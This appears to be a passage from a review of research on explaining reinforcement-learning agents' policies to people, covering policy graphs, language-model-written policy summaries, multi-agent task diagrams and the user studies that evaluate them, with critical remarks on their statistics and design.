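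McCalmone and colleagues also tested CAPS graphs of different sizes. They report that the size chosen by their score gave the best combination of comprehension and clear actions within nodes (measured as low entropy), though not necessarily the best comprehension. Once readers had found the right node, about 90% of them chose the right action. Size therefore seems to matter mainly for finding the node, since a larger graph has more nodes to search and more labels to tell apart.

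### Confidence before and after "what if" questions

The journal version adds a second study, on graphs that also show the number of steps left and the chance of failing. Liu and colleagues recruited students at Wake Forest University, about three quarters of whom knew little or nothing about reinforcement learning. Participants read a description of the environment and rated their confidence from 0 to 3. They then saw the CAPS graph and gave the number of steps the agent would need, its chance of failing from the start, and its action in one of the nodes. They could then ask up to three "what if" questions with the interactive tool before rating their confidence again.

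| | Mountain Car | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 44 | 51 |
| More confident afterwards | 47.7% | 29.4% |
| No change | 34.1% | 51.0% |
| Less confident afterwards | 18.2% | 19.6% |
| Right number of steps | 79.5% | 60.8% |
| Right chance of failing | 97.7% | 94.1% |
| Right action | 97.7% | 96.1% |

According to the abstract, 68.2% of users became more confident, a figure that doesn't appear in the tables. It equals 30 of the 44 Mountain Car participants, but only 21 gave a higher rating the second time. The other nine may have started at the highest level and stayed there, since Liu and colleagues make that allowance when they discuss the gridworld. Even if those nine had no room to improve, it is wrong to count them as having become more confident.

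Average confidence, as calculated here from the ratings at each starting level, rose from about 1.9 to 2.5 in Mountain Car and from about 2.4 to 2.6 in the gridworld. These modest gains are hard to interpret. No group went without the "what if" questions, so people may have become more confident simply by spending time on the task. The two ratings also covered different subjects, the environment in the first and the agent's behaviour in the second.

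People can be confident in a wrong answer. In the gridworld, all nine participants who started at level 1 gave the right number of steps, compared with only 55% of the 31 who started at level 3. Liu and colleagues suggest that confident people relied on what they thought they knew about the environment instead of reading the graph, and suspect that many counted squares in the picture.

Participants who gained confidence tended to answer better. In Mountain Car, 95% of them gave the right number of steps, compared with 75% of those who lost confidence and 60% of those whose rating didn't change. However, everyone answered these questions before using the "what if" tool, so the answers can't measure what they learned from it. The graph also displays the number of steps and the chance of failing in each node, so participants only had to find the right number. Understanding would mean being able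 to work out something the graph doesn't display, such as what the car would do if its engine were stronger.

### Summaries written by a language model

Confidence and accuracy came apart in a larger study too, which compared written summaries with highlight videos. *From Actions to Words* presents SySLLM, a method that has a language model describe an agent's policy in plain text. It works as follows:

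1. Run the agent and translate each observation and action into a short caption, such as "facing a locked door with a key to the left" and "move forward".
2. Give the language model the captions and rewards, a description of the environment and instructions for a concise summary. If the record is too long, the model summarises it in parts and then summarises the summaries.
3. Generate several candidate summaries and convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
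4. Rank the candidates by their distance from the average and choose one from the middle of the ranking, so that the text is fairly typical but keeps some specific detail.

The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, a model several generations behind current ones. In one gridworld, the agent has to find a key and unlock a door. According to the summary of a short-sighted agent, the agent follows the wall on its right and reacts only to nearby objects. This describes a strategy, which a list of likely next actions would not do.

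To check the model's summaries, the researchers asked graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning to watch two minutes of each agent and write their own. They then split all the summaries into single claims and compared them, giving half credit for partial matches. On average, the model's summaries covered 84% of the students' claims, and the students' summaries supported 84% of the model's claims.

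The experts' ratings compare the text with their impressions of a short video, not with the policy. In Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, one agent chose every action at random. Its summary describes the behaviour as predictable and attributes the agent's repeated failures to not learning from earlier ones. The experts still supported 93% of the summary's claims, the highest share for any of the eight agents, which suggests that fluent text can make random behaviour sound like a bad plan.

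The user study had 192 participants, recruited through the website Prolific, and used three agents in the key-and-door world: one goal-directed, one short-sighted and one that acted at random. Participants first watched two minutes of either the goal-directed or the short-sighted agent, then rated a written summary and a highlight video of that agent. The written summary got higher ratings on all eight scales, and 75.5% of participants preferred it.

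Participants then saw only one kind of summary, text or video, and for each agent had to choose which of three 20-second clips showed the agent described. This comes closer to testing whether people grasp a strategy, because they had to recognise it in new behaviour. Both groups did better than guessing, with no significant difference between text and video for any agent. With about 96 people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points, so the result doesn't establish that the two are equally good. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident in their choice than those who watched the video, but not significantly more accurate.

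One participant liked that the language model's text explained why the agent turned at seemingly random corners. The model received only captions of what the agent did, so any reason in the text was an interpretation. A policy graph gives fewer reasons, but a reader can check its arrows against recorded moves. Nobody seems to have compared text summaries and policy graphs directly.

### Drawing what a team does

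Behavior is harder to predict when several agents act at once, each with its own policy and a view of only the nearby squares. Drawing a separate graph for each agent can mislead readers. Suppose two robots both go north in 30% of runs. In another 35%, the first goes north and the second goes south, and in the remaining 35%, the first goes south and the second goes north. Each robot goes north in 65% of runs, so someone reading the separate graphs may predict that both will go north together, which is the least common of the three outcomes.

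*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* draws one Hasse diagram per run to show the order of the whole team's tasks. The algorithm goes through each robot's list of completed tasks. It creates a node for each new task, or adds the robot's number to the existing node if another robot has already shared in that task. It then draws an arrow from each task to the robot's next one and removes every arrow that a longer path makes redundant.

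Suppose robot 1 does tasks A, C and D, robot 2 does B and C, and robot 3 does A and D. Robots that share a task do it together. The result is:

```
  start --> A (robots 1, 3) --+
                              +--> C (robots 1, 2) --> D (robots 1, 3)
  start --> B (robot 2) ------+
```

Robot 3's list gives an arrow from A to D, but the algorithm removes it because the path through C already puts A before D. There is no arrow between A and B because the lists don't show which came first. The researchers prove that every path keeps each robot's tasks in their true order, and that each robot's full list lies on at least one path.

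The proof covers a single run. To show what the team usually does, the researchers simulate 100 runs and display the three most frequent diagrams. This works only if some diagrams repeat, and in a test with nine robots and seven tasks, all 100 runs gave different diagrams.

A study tested the summaries on 20 people recruited through university mailing lists. Each participant used both the new summaries and separate CAPS-style graphs for each robot, in random order, and answered six questions with each format. The questions asked which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another. Participants averaged 4.25 right answers with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs, a significant difference, and took about as long with both.

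Some of these were yes-or-no questions, which guessing gets right half the time, so 3.1 out of 6 may be little better than chance. The new summaries also came with a table of each robot's tasks and a written list of ordering rules, so the study doesn't show how much the diagrams contributed. Some participants may have answered mostly from the table.

Participants rated the summaries on seven scales, including understanding and trustworthiness. Only completeness differed significantly (p ≈ 0.04). If the scales were independent and there were no real differences, at least one of the seven would still have a 30% chance of falling below 0.05. People answered more questions correctly with the new summaries but didn't feel that they understood much more. This is the opposite of the pattern in the SySLLM study.

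The researchers also generate answers to questions about when robots do a task, why they don't do it, and what they do next. The answers distinguish conditions that must be met first from those that may have to be. In the example above, an answer about when robot 2 does B could add that A "may" need to be complete, because the diagram doesn't specify their order. In a second study, with 21 participants, people predicted behaviour significantly better with these answers than with explanations that left out the uncertain conditions, and they rated these answers higher on all seven scales. The scenario had only four robots and four tasks. For a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the method produced 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones, which would be too many to be useful.

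### Planted faults and justified trust

No published study seems to have given people a policy graph of an agent with a planted fault and asked them to find it. Liu and colleagues leave faulty agents to future work and mention an abstract with initial results. The closest experiment is probably Huang and colleagues' study with Pong, but its participants saw sets of critical states rather than a graph. Researchers have used clusters and graphs to find weaknesses in their own agents, such as the stalled cook in Overcooked, but they knew the environments well and could go back to the recorded states.

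A suitable test would mix sound and faulty agents and count false alarms as well as faults found, since a reader who calls every agent faulty finds every fault. It should also include rare faults, which even a perfect reader would miss if the graph leaves out unlikely arrows, as a SAMDP does. Testing the same readers with complete graphs would help show whether they missed a fault because of the graph or because they misread it.

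Trust needs a similar comparison, because more trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. In the study of robot teams, participants rated their trust after learning how many questions they had answered correctly, so some may simply have trusted the summaries that had earned them a larger bonus. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* raises a related objection to an earlier study of human-robot teams, that self-reported trust doesn't show whether people understood the system.

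A better measure is what people do. Suppose one agent succeeds in 95% of runs and another in 60%. Before each run, participants decide whether to let the agent act or do the task themselves, and they are paid based on the result. If a policy graph helps, they should let the first agent run more often than the second, and take over from the second mainly in the situations where it tends to fail.
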